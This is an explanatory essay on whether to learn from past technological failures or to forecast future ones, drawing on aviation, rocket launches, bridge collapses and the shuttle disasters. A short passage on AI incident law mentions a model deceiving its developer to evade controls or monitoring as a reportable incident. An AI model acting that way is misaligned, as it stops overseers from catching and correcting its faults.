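# Learning from Past Technological Mistakes, and the Case for Forecasting Future Technologies Instead

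## The question: study past mistakes or study the future?

Societies that adopt a new technology can prepare for its dangers by studying what went wrong with earlier ones or by trying to forecast what the new one will do. Most do some of both, and how to divide the effort is an open question. The physicist Stephen Hawking favoured studying the future in a short speech in Cambridge on 19 October 2016, when he opened the £10 million Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, the centre joins Cambridge with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley to study what AI will mean for civilisation. In *LCFI Launch*, the centre's transcript of the speech, Hawking (2016) called history "mostly the history of stupidity" and found it "a welcome change that people are studying instead the future of intelligence".

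He gave no argument for this. The remark was a play on the centre's name in a speech of a few minutes, and it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out thesis. He went straight on to credit human intelligence with everything civilisation has achieved, from mastering fire to growing food, although he had just described history as mostly stupidity. Later he hoped that AI might undo some of the damage industrialisation did to the natural world, which is itself a lesson drawn from an earlier technology. He also told his audience that "we cannot predict" what people might achieve with AI's help, which does not help the case for studying the future. Readers of the press could easily think he had said more than he did, because ScienceAlert inserted its own line between his two sentences: "we seem to make the same mistakes over and over again". Many people do hold the view behind the joke seriously,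 and it has a long history.

### What Santayana and Hegel wrote

The best-known defence of remembering the past comes from the Spanish-born philosopher George Santayana, who wrote, "Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Santayana* calls this probably his most famous sentence and one of his least accurately quoted. It appears on page 284 of the first volume of *The Life of Reason* (1905). The passage is about progress in general, not history as an academic subject, and does not mention accidents or machines.

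Santayana argues that progress depends on keeping what one has learned. A creature that retains nothing has no base to improve on and stays an infant forever. He describes three ages of the mind. The young are too easily distracted to retain anything. Adults graft new habits onto old instincts, which he considers true progress. The old repeat what they remember and stop adjusting to a changing world. On the following page he writes, "In a moving world readaptation is the price of longevity." So he thought memory was necessary but not enough. Quoting him as promising that those who remember the past will avoid repeating it adds a claim he did not make.

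The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who lectured on world history in Berlin between 1822 and 1831, said the opposite. He says in *Philosophy of History* that experience and history teach that nations and their rulers "never have learned anything from history" and have never acted on principles they drew from it. Unlike Hawking, he gives a reason. Each period's circumstances are so distinctive that statesmen must decide by looking at those circumstances alone, and general principles don't help under the pressure of great events. He gives the example of the French Revolution's leaders, who kept appealing to Greek and Roman models. Hegel thought nothing could be shallower, because the ancient republics and modern France had so little in common.

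Hegel's target is narrower than the quotation suggests. He is criticising what he calls pragmatic history, the kind written to supply morals, and in particular the Swiss historian Johannes von Müller, who compiled political maxims for princes and counted in his letters how many he had produced that week. Hegel allows that examples of virtue are useful for teaching children, and that a broad and thorough view of historical relations, such as Montesquieu's, can yield true and interesting reflections. The wording also deserves some caution, because Hegel never prepared these lectures for print and English readers have them in translation. The foreword to the German edition, *Die Vernunft in der Geschichte* (Hegel, 1994), explains that his first editors worked from his notes and his students' notebooks, and that they dropped whole sentences of his manuscript and altered others.

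The two sayings are compatible, since Santayana describes what happens to people who forget the past, while Hegel says that nations have not in fact profited from remembering it. But a single government that demonstrably acted on a lesson from history would refute Hegel's "never". He also presents his claim as something history teaches, which implies that at least one reader of history has learned something. His reason for the claim is harder to dismiss. If a new situation differs from every old one in the respects that matter, an accurate memory of the old ones will not help.

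### Three claims that people run together

Someone who nods along to Hawking's remark is probably accepting three things at once:

- Societies repeat their technological mistakes.
- Studying history does not stop them from doing so.
- Scholars should therefore move their effort to forecasting.

Repeated mistakes alone are weak evidence that studying past mistakes fails. Suppose 100 firms adopt a hazardous process. If nobody had studied past accidents, 40 of them would repeat an old error, but because some managers have read the reports, only 25 do. Study has prevented 15 accidents, but nobody writes reports on accidents that didn't happen, so an observer sees only the 25 repeated errors and can easily conclude that firms never learn. Testing whether study works requires comparing firms that had the lesson with firms that did not, or accident rates before and after the lesson spread.

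Even if studying past mistakes achieved nothing, that wouldn't show that forecasting works. Forecasting might fail too. A manager who ignores a report on the last explosion because the repair is expensive can ignore a forecast of the next one for the same reason.

Hegel doubted that people can learn from history because he thought each period was too peculiar for earlier cases to guide it. If he was right, forecasts of how a new technology will behave lose most of their basis too, because they rely on measured trends, earlier technologies, or theories supported by past observations. Some regularities, such as those in the growth of computing power, might carry over from one period to the next while lessons about human error do not, but a defender of forecasting would need evidence for this.

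Even if history teaches a great deal, forecasting could still deserve more effort, because what matters is how much one more scholar would add. If thousands of people already study the past and a few dozen study the future, the next recruit might do more good studying the future. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, argues for studying the future without assuming that history is useless. So researchers have to measure the value of historical lessons and the value of forecasts separately, then compare them.

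### How a lesson reaches a later decision

A lesson is a claim about cause and effect that someone draws from a past episode to guide a later decision. It can get lost at five points between the episode and the decision, and an invented case shows all five.

Suppose a boiler bursts in a laundry because a worker has wedged its safety valve shut. To learn from the accident, somebody has to record it, which the owner may not want, and then somebody has to find the cause. An investigator who stops at the wedge will blame the worker, who will be dismissed. One who asks why the wedge was there may discover that the valve leaked steam over the ironing tables and that the management had refused for months to replace it, and this finding leads to a better valve.

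Ten years later, a hospital buys a monitor whose alarm goes off so often that nurses silence it. The boiler finding can help the hospital only if someone notices that in both places people disabled a safeguard that kept interrupting their work. This is an analogy, an inference that a new case will go as an old one did because the two are alike in stated respects. The wording of the lesson matters, because "maintain your boilers" is too specific to be applied in a hospital and "be careful" is too vague to be useful anywhere. Someone must also still remember the lesson after ten years, when the investigator has retired and the report is in a box. Finally, someone with a budget has to act on it, in this case by paying for a monitor with fewer false alarms.

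If a lesson has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps, and the chances are independent, it gets through all of them with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A society could therefore be fairly competent at every step and still lose two lessons in three. It also matters where the losses occur. If recording, explaining, carrying over and remembering each succeed 90% of the time, but people act on what they know only 20% of the time, the overall rate is 13%. Perfecting the other four steps would raise it to 20%, while getting people to act 40% of the time would raise it to 26%. Real steps are not independent (an organisation that hides its accidents is probably also slow to fix them), so these figures are only an illustration.

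Santayana worried about failing to remember the past. Hegel worried mainly about failing to apply a finding to a new case, and the second half of his sentence is about failing to act. Someone who says only that history is full of stupidity hasn't identified which step fails, and the remedy depends on that. If investigators keep getting causes wrong, the remedy is better history, but if nobody acts, more study of either the past or the future will do little.

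### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a statement about what will happen by a given date, precise enough that someone can later mark it right or wrong. It usually comes with a probability, as in "Before 1 January 2030 a cargo ship with no crew aboard will cross the Atlantic: 30%." "Autonomous shipping will transform trade" is not a forecast, because no outcome would show whether it was right.

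A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future. A port authority might describe a year in which half its traffic arrives without crews and an intruder diverts one of the ships, to see which of its procedures would fail. The authority doesn't need to estimate how likely that year is. Adding detail makes a scenario more useful for this purpose but less probable, because each added event also has to happen.

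Forecasters often start with a reference class, the set of past cases they group the new one with, and its base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose a city wants to know whether its new bridge will open late. In the region, 35 of the last 50 bridges opened late, so the base rate is 70%. But ten of those 50 used an unfamiliar material, as the new one will, and nine of the ten were late. Using only those ten raises the estimate to 90%, but that estimate is based on much less evidence, and the data don't show which class is right.

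The Cambridge launch shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. The centre's academic director, the philosopher Huw Price, called the creation of machine intelligence "likely to be a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event", which would leave its reference class empty. In the same announcement, the university's summary of Hawking's speech put the rise of AI on a par with the industrial revolution, which gives the class at least one member. Either way, anyone who wants a base rate has to get it from historians or people doing historical work, so studying the past and studying the future are less separate than Hawking's remark implies.

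Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions and about 70 of the events occur, she is well calibrated at that level. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

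The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, catches the difference. For a single forecast it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*p* − *o*)²

An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her forecasts, and lower is better. The forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a rival says 80% on half the days, and it rains on 80% of those, and he says 20% on the rest, and it rains on 20% of those. He is just as well calibrated as she is, but he averages 0.16.

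Forecasters also get their best expected score by announcing the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has probability *q* and announces *p* has an expected score of *q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For someone who believes the probability is 80%, announcing 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, and announcing 100% gives 0.20.

For a forecast to affect a decision, someone has to make it in a form that others can check, someone has to score it, and the people in charge have to believe it and act on it. A forecast is about the new case from the start, so no one has to apply it to that case as a separate step. That difficulty arises earlier, when the forecaster picks a reference class or decides how far a trend will run.

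People can score a forecast only after its date has passed, which is too late for the decision it was meant to inform, so in practice they judge it by the forecaster's earlier record. Someone who forecasts next month's weather builds that record quickly, but someone who forecasts technology thirty years ahead may retire before anyone can score their first forecast.

Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to judge. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of catastrophic failure each year, and it fails once in a century. A forecaster who said 0% every year would average a score of 0.0100, and one who correctly said 1% would average 0.0099. The scores are nearly identical, but the difference between the forecasts would matter a great deal to a town deciding whether to build the plant next to a school.

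A successful warning can look like a wrong forecast. Suppose an engineer gives a dam an 80% chance of failing within five years, the owners reinforce it, and it stands. She gets a poor Brier score of 0.64. She can avoid this by forecasting an 80% chance of failure if nobody reinforces the dam, but once the owners reinforce it, nobody can score that forecast.

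## How accidents make a technology safer

Learning from accidents should be easiest when the same kind of machine keeps failing in service, because each new case is nearly identical to the old ones. Commercial aviation is the standard example. The same model of airliner can fly for decades with many airlines, and a crash is too public to hide.

### From a crash to a rule

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport in bad weather flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach when they were about 44 miles out. They took the clearance as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, but the controller assumed they would stay high until they had passed the hills.

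The aircraft carried one recorder for flight data such as altitude and speed, and another for sound in the cockpit. On the sound recording, the captain says that his chart gives 3,400 feet as the minimum altitude for that stretch, then decides that the clearance lets him go lower. Without the sound recording, investigators would have known that the aircraft was too low but could only have guessed why.

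The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, concluded that the crew had descended too early because air traffic procedures left pilots and controllers unsure of each other's responsibilities. The board can only recommend changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make them compulsory. The FAA required pilots to hold their last assigned altitude until they reach a published segment of the route. It also ordered airlines to fit a device that sounds an alarm when the plane is too close to the ground.

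Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had misread the same clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the ridge. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA created one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers have sent more than two million reports to NASA, which removes the names. The FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

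Flying has become far safer. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a one in 350,000 risk of death per boarding in 1968–77 and a one in 13.7 million risk in 2018–22. The risk roughly halved every ten years. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one per 5.8 million flights.

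Crash investigations don't account for all of the fall in the death rate, because engines and weather forecasts improved over the same decades. The altitude rule is better evidence of learning, since every step from the accident to the rule is on record. In adopting it, a government also acted on a lesson from the past, which Hegel said had never happened, though he was thinking of statesmen and revolutions.

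### Rocket launches

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) measured learning across a whole industry by studying orbital rockets, which fail often enough for statistical analysis. Madsen and Desai reviewed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the odds that the next launch would fail.

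The more failures an organisation had experienced, the less likely its next launch was to fail. Successes brought no comparable improvement. Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly organisations forget, by letting the effect of past experience fade over time. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, about 70% of the knowledge from failures and about 4% of the knowledge from successes would remain after three years. Earlier evidence had also suggested that organisations lose knowledge. Park (2023) describes how Lockheed's cost of building its TriStar airliner fell with experience, then rose after production slowed and stayed above the earlier level for the rest of the programme.

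Desai says organisations learn more from failure because it sends managers looking for solutions and makes them more open-minded, as reported in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). He gives the example of the space shuttle. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little about it. In January 2003 foam struck the wing of Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. NASA suspended flights, and investigators recommended 29 changes. The accident board concluded that the real problem was NASA's earlier failure to deal with repeated foam strikes, according to Spaceflight Now's *20 years after Columbia disaster, lessons learned still in sharp focus*. Desai advises organisations to study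 near misses like the Atlantis launch instead of waiting for a disaster.

### Finding learning in random numbers

Researchers who watch organisations at work tend to be much less impressed by how those organisations learn. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. She concluded that many failures go unreported as a result. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, suspected that part of the disagreement came from the statistics.

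The usual method explains each new outcome by two running totals. In simplified form, researchers fit

chance of failure on the next try = *a* + *b* × (successes so far) + *c* × (failures so far)

and if *c* comes out negative, they conclude that past failures made the next one less likely. Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai among the users of this method.

They tested it on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier results, so no learning could take place. In the example they print, six attempts failed. When they included only the total of past successes, they correctly found an effect of practically zero. When they added the total of past failures, *c* came out at −0.031 and was statistically significant by the usual test. Taken literally, this means each failure cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, even though that chance was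 only 1% to begin with.

They then repeated the exercise on 1,000 new sets of random data. In one passage they report getting a falsely significant result about half the time, and in another, more than 99% of the time. A sound test would give one only 5% of the time.

A much shorter record shows where the false result comes from. Suppose a company has three successful launches, a failure, four successes, another failure and two more successes. Cutting the record after each failure gives three pieces. In the first, the number of past failures stays at 0 while past successes climb from 0 to 3, and the failure comes when past successes are highest. In the second, past successes climb from 3 to 7, and the failure again comes at the highest number. This has to happen because both pieces end at a failure. A line fitted to failures against past successes therefore slopes upward in both pieces, by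 0.3 per success in the first and 0.2 in the second. The last piece contains no failure, so its line is flat.

The estimate of *b* measures how the predicted risk changes with an extra success while the number of past failures stays the same, so it is in effect an average of those slopes. Since one slope is zero and the rest are positive, the average is positive, and successes seem to cause failures. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope. But the failure rate over the whole record isn't rising, so something in the equation has to offset the increase in predicted risk from each success. The only other variable is the total of past failures, so its coefficient, *c*, comes out negative, which looks like learning.

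A second fault is what econometricians call the unit root problem. Researchers call an estimate significant if dividing it by its standard error gives a result beyond about ±1.96. That cut-off is right only if the effects of past shocks die away. A running total keeps every past outcome, so it drifts further and further from its expected value, and results beyond ±1.96 become common even when there is no effect.

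This casts doubt on the launch study, because random data produce both halves of its main finding, that failures help and that successes appear not to. The same doubt applies to statistical work on airlines. Desai cites research showing that older airlines, which have had more failures, have fewer accidents, but Bennett and Snyder also got false results from random data when they used an organisation's age instead of its count of successes. They don't claim to have refuted any particular study, since each adds its own controls, which may reduce the problem. Giving older experience less weight, as Madsen and Desai did, should also help with the unit root, though not necessarily with the induced slope.

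### The test on liver transplants

To fix this, Bennett and Snyder count only the failures in a fixed number of recent attempts. On random data, this sliding window gave an average effect of zero. When they simulated real learning, with a 10% failure rate that fell by one percentage point for each failure in the last five attempts, the method recovered the correct effect.

They then applied both methods to US liver transplants between 1989 and 2011, using records of whether each patient had died within a day of the operation. With the old method, past deaths appeared to make later deaths significantly less likely across 41,704 transplants at 99 centres. But when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

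The researchers' corrected test covered about 111,600 transplants and measured whether a death at one operation changed the risk at the same centre's next one. If anything, the risk rose by 0.74 percentage points from a base of about 1.1%, but the estimate was very uncertain, and the link disappeared when they looked at deaths within a month or a year. Deaths further back among the previous ten transplants made no clear difference. They found no direct evidence that centres learned from failure.

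I would not read this as showing that transplant surgeons don't learn.

 

The centres did a transplant about every nine days on average, so ten operations cover roughly three months, too short a period to detect improvement at a hospital that took half a year to revise its procedures. The regression also removes any improvement that all centres shared in a given year. The same method would have missed the effect of the FAA's altitude rule, because the rule applied to every airline at once.

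No one seems to have rerun the launch data with a sliding window. The critique is still well regarded. Strategy Science (2026), which published it, gave it its best paper award nine years later, and the awards committee warned that research on mergers and alliances may share the flaw. Researchers still work with accumulated failures. Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park followed more than 300 Californian heart surgeons from 2003 to 2018. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that the surgeons improved as their patient deaths accumulated, up to a point, and then got worse. Whether the initial improvement is real depends on what other variables the regression included.

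*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) looks at how long runs of failure last in all three fields, rather than at running totals. Performance improved, but the losing streaks lasted longer than they would if people simply learned from each failure, so both learning and luck seem to affect the results.

The launch industry's overall record doesn't suggest rapid learning either. NASA counted 142 failures in 2,309 orbital launches between 1989 and 2017, or about 6%. That is better than the 9% in Madsen and Desai's data, which go back to 1957, but the rate has improved little over the past fifty years. New rockets keep replacing proven ones, so individual organisations could be learning while the industry's average barely improves.

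### When accidents do teach

Airlines make tens of millions of similar flights a year, few of them fail, and investigators can usually find out why. Schulze and colleagues note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for organisational learning comes largely from settings like this, where failures are rare and their causes are clear. Rocket engineers have a harder time finding causes, and NASA lists the system responsible as unknown in 20% of the launch failures it counted.

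Outcomes can also mislead people about whether a process was sound. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, distinguish spurious successes, in which a faulty process turns out well, from spurious failures, in which a sound process turns out badly. The Atlantis launch was a spurious success. Hospitals must see many spurious failures, because very sick patients sometimes die after faultless operations. A surgeon who changes her technique after every death will therefore sometimes abandon a good one.

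An industry also has to survive its failures to learn from them. After a fatal crash, engineers can fix the same fault in thousands of other aircraft, which would be impossible if the first failure left no chance to try again.

It helps if the people who investigate are not the people who failed. In experiments described in University of Chicago's *Why you may learn less from failure than success*, participants learned less from their own failures than from their own successes, even when they were paid to learn, but they learned equally well from other people's failures and successes. Ayelet Fishbach, a psychologist who worked on the experiments, thinks people tune out when they fail because failing hurts their self-esteem. Ten years of data on 71 heart surgeons show a similar pattern. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues'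 failures than from their colleagues' successes. The induced slope biases results towards learning from one's own failures, so it is unlikely to explain this finding. Michael Lapré, who studied Formula One teams, told Vanderbilt University that an objective analysis of root causes greatly improves the chance of learning, and that finger-pointing gets in the way.

Finally, someone must have the power to require the repair. Dahlin and colleagues report that over 25 years the risk of dying in a car accident fell by 50% and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. They warn that new definitions and better measurement explain part of that rise and that critics dispute the figures, but they see little or no improvement in hospitals. They attribute the difference largely to how clearly outcomes reflect what people did. Regulators' powers probably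 matter too, since a transport regulator can order the same repair on every vehicle of a type, while changing how thousands of wards work is much harder.

### How far AI meets these conditions

AI systems provide enough trials, because people use the popular ones millions of times a day, and most failures so far have been survivable. Companies can also keep complete logs, which investigators can use like a flight recorder. But developers replace their models within months, whereas the Boeing 727 flew for decades, so a repair to one model may not carry over to the next. And a log records what a model did but not why. Engineers can't trace a failure to a cracked part, and retraining a model to stop one kind of error may change its behaviour elsewhere.

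Public records of AI failures rely mainly on the press. Volunteers and researchers have run the AI Incident Database since 2020, and the OECD has a monitor that gathers incidents from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it or that journalists paid more attention. Aviation statisticians divide accidents by the number of flights, but nobody has a comparable count of AI use. Journalists also rarely see internal logs, so an entry may describe the harm well but include almost nothing about its cause.

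Companies that have the logs now have some legal duties to report incidents. Since January 2026 California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. This second category is close to near-miss reporting, because no one has to have been hurt. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but it will anonymise and combine the details, so rival developers may not learn what to fix.

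Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A narrow escape like United's in 1974 would generally not meet that definition.

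Neither California's law nor the EU's sets up a standing, independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, so the company whose model failed will usually be the first to explain why. California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but its law doesn't let the state order changes to a model. By contrast, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

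## How lessons are forgotten or fail to spread

An industry can also forget a lesson. Engineers find out why a bridge fell and change how they build, and a few decades later their successors make a similar mistake. In 1977 Paul Sibly, who had written a doctoral thesis on structural failures at the University of London, and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, pointed out that this seemed to have happened with large metal bridges about every thirty years.

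### The thirty-year pattern

Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents. A handful involved bridges that collapsed even though the designers had followed the accepted methods of their day. The structural engineer Sean Brady describes the causes:

| Year | Bridge | Type | What went wrong | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | The girders buckled sideways, and the ties meant as a reserve added to the load | – |
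| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | The designer had not allowed enough for the wind | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Members under compression buckled | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | Suspension | The light deck moved in the wind until it broke up | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled because of slight distortions and stresses left by welding | 30 |

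All six bridges fell during construction or within about two years of opening, so rust and old age were not to blame.

Sibly and Walker thought that engineers design cautiously while a type of bridge is new. When those bridges stand up, engineers make the next ones longer, lighter and cheaper. As the bridges get bigger, some effect that hardly mattered in the early ones becomes critical to whether they stand. By then engineers have forgotten why the first designs were so cautious and how far the method was safe to use, and somebody, in their words, "simply extended the design method once too often". Sibly and Walker speculated that thirty years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between generations of engineers.

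Henry Petroski, the Duke University civil engineering professor who made the pattern famous, describes the other half of the cycle in *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012). After a collapse, engineers often turn to an untried type of bridge, and it succeeds because they take little for granted. After the Tay disaster, for example, the railway company took its next big bridge, across the Firth of Forth, away from the Tay's designer. His replacements built a massive cantilever, then an unfamiliar type, and it was so successful that engineers around the world copied it. One of the copies was the Quebec Bridge, whose main span was to be almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's. It fell during construction, killing 75 of the 86 people working on it.

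Sibly and Walker's explanation fits the Tacoma Narrows Bridge best. Wind had been wrecking suspension bridges since 1818, and by the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that the deck had to be stiff. He reviewed earlier collapses before designing his own bridges, and used stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to hold the deck steady. This worked so well that by the 1900s hardly anyone worried about the wind. Later designers left out the stays, which they considered redundant, and eventually the trusses too. At Tacoma, Leon Moisseiff designed a deck that weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 on New York's George Washington Bridge, and a 42-mile-per-hour wind destroyed it.

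The trusses were still visible on the Brooklyn Bridge, but engineers had forgotten the reason for them. Because the trusses worked, there were few new collapses to remind anyone. Several new suspension bridges had moved in the wind during the 1930s, and engineers had added cables to steady them, but they couldn't agree on where the cables should go because they did not fully understand the motion.

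The Dee Bridge collapse is hard to explain as a forgotten lesson. Engineers thought the wrought-iron ties made the girders safer, but the ties added to the load. The whole profession shared this error.

The generation gap is also hard to reconcile with how long each type had been in use. Suspension bridges were more than a century old when Tacoma Narrows fell. Steel box girders had developed rapidly only in the 1960s, according to Firth in *Learning from history*, so many of the engineers who introduced them must still have been working in 1970. Perhaps failures depend on the time since a disaster last frightened the profession, whatever type of bridge it involved. Petroski admits he has no good explanation for why the gaps are so regular.

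### How much the regularity proves

The four gaps average about 31 years, and each is within three years of that average. If failures of this kind happened at random, once every 31 years on average, a given gap would have about a 7% chance of falling between 28 and 34 years. The chance that all four would do so is about one in 40,000.

But this calculation assumes that Sibly and Walker had only these failures to choose from. If their 143 accidents were spread evenly over the 123 years from 1847 to 1970, any six-year window would contain about seven. If one in seven was dramatic enough to go on the list, each window would have a 63% chance of containing at least one candidate, and the chance of finding one at all four steps would be about one in six.

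Sibly and Walker didn't have a free choice of examples, since the Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows collapses would be on almost anyone's list of famous bridge disasters. But anyone who searches a long list of past events for a pattern is likely to find one, and Sibly and Walker were careful to present the timing as a point for discussion rather than a serious observation.

In a passage from a 1995 book that CBS News' *Bridge Inspection And Testing* reprints, Petroski says that Sibly and Walker noticed the gaps between earlier failures, worked out that another was due around 1970, and then looked at that period and found two. These two failures are not an independent test of the pattern, because two structural engineers in Britain in 1977 almost certainly already knew what had happened at Milford Haven. They would be much better evidence if Sibly and Walker had made the prediction in 1965.

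### Petroski's forecast

In 1993 Petroski predicted that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck. He based the date on the pattern, but he also had engineering reasons. As he recalled in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, engineers had intended cable-stayed bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but in the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet. The cables were also vibrating unexpectedly, often when it rained. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, written before 2000, reports his forecast as the catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge somewhere in the world in or around 2000.

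Petroski acknowledged in American Scientist (2004) that no completed cable-stayed bridge had yet failed catastrophically. Engineers had seen the vibrations and were fitting dampers, which work like shock absorbers. On one Chinese bridge, the cables had swung by as much as four feet until engineers fitted dampers to all of them. The engineers may have prevented a disaster, but they were reacting to movements they could see, and there is no sign that they were acting on the thirty-year pattern.

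Petroski argued that two other bridges, both footbridges, fulfilled the prediction, because designers had again pushed a routine method past its limits without noticing. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed three days later because it swayed sideways under the crowd. The Passerelle Solferino, a new bridge in Paris, had done the same the year before. People push slightly to the side with every step, and the designers had not allowed for that. Once a bridge began to move, walkers fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more.

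Two years later he was less sure. He wrote for AISC that the closure "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure", but asked whether the real failure might just be late. In August 2007, the I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed. Petroski, who had not yet studied the case, said that "2007 might still be in the range", according to Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*. Brady reports that he later ruled it out because the cause was undersized gusset plates (the steel plates that join the beams) rather than a new type of behaviour.

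Ruling out Minneapolis was reasonable because the pattern concerned only designs that engineers had stretched too far, the cause was unknown when he gave the interview, and the bridge had stood for 40 years.

The Millennium Bridge illustrates the mechanism well, but it doesn't show that the forecast came true. It was not cable-stayed, it did not collapse, and it reopened in February 2002. If a temporary closure counts as a major failure in 2000, then temporary closures between 1847 and 1999 should count too, and those probably did not come thirty years apart, though someone would have to check. Crowds had already made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway sideways in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987.

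Petroski wrote that the next test of the hypothesis would come around 2030, and he still considered the cable-stayed bridge the type most likely to fail. Some bridge is almost certain to fail around then. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a set of 503 failures, of which only eight happened during construction. The average bridge in the set had stood for 52.5 years. These are mostly ordinary failures of old bridges, unlike the six in the pattern, so the criteria for a useful test have to be set in advance. They could require the collapse of a bridge that met the design standards of its day, during construction or within a few years of opening, because of an effect those standards did not cover.

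Adding the shortest and longest past gaps to 2000 gives a window from 2028 to 2033. If such collapses happen at random, once every 31 years on average, there is about an 18% chance of at least one in those six years. If the cycle is real, the chance is much higher, perhaps 90%. A collapse in the window would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the cycle by about five, and six years without one would divide them by about eight. But this window depends on counting the Millennium Bridge as part of the cycle. If it doesn't belong, the regular cycle has already broken down.

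Engineers may forget lessons in the way Sibly and Walker described even if the thirty-year interval between major bridge failures is a coincidence. An engineer can't do much with a predicted date for the next failure, but can ask which of a design's assumptions were last checked when bridges were half as long.

### Challenger and Columbia

Different firms in different countries made the bridge mistakes, so NASA's two space shuttle losses are a better test of whether an organisation remembers its own lessons. The losses were 17 years apart, and a full public inquiry followed the first.

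The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

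Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam struck its wing, a quite different technical fault from Challenger's, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found much the same history behind both accidents. In each case NASA had known about the damage for years and kept flying, and managers took each safe return as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate it. Over 22 years they came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance job. The board also found that NASA's safety staff had again become too few and too dependent on the programme they were supposed to check, and that the hierarchy was again keeping engineers' worries from reaching senior managers.

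The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the gradual acceptance of such damage the normalisation of deviance. When she began studying Challenger, she expected to find managers who had broken the rules. Instead she found in the National Archives that they had followed NASA's procedures consistently. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how people who follow the rules can still end up accepting a dangerous fault:

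- O-ring damage first appeared on the second shuttle flight. After a damaged flight there was often one with less damage or none, so engineers believed that they had fixed the problem.
- When the damage was worse than they had come to expect, the circumstances seemed so unusual that they didn't expect them to recur.
- When damage became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

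Each decision to fly became a precedent for the next. Stopping to fully analyze an ambiguous problem would have meant missing deadlines, which NASA needed to meet partly to secure funding from Congress. The senior officials who reviewed every launch could have intervened, but they depended on information from the project engineers, who had already concluded that the risk was acceptable.
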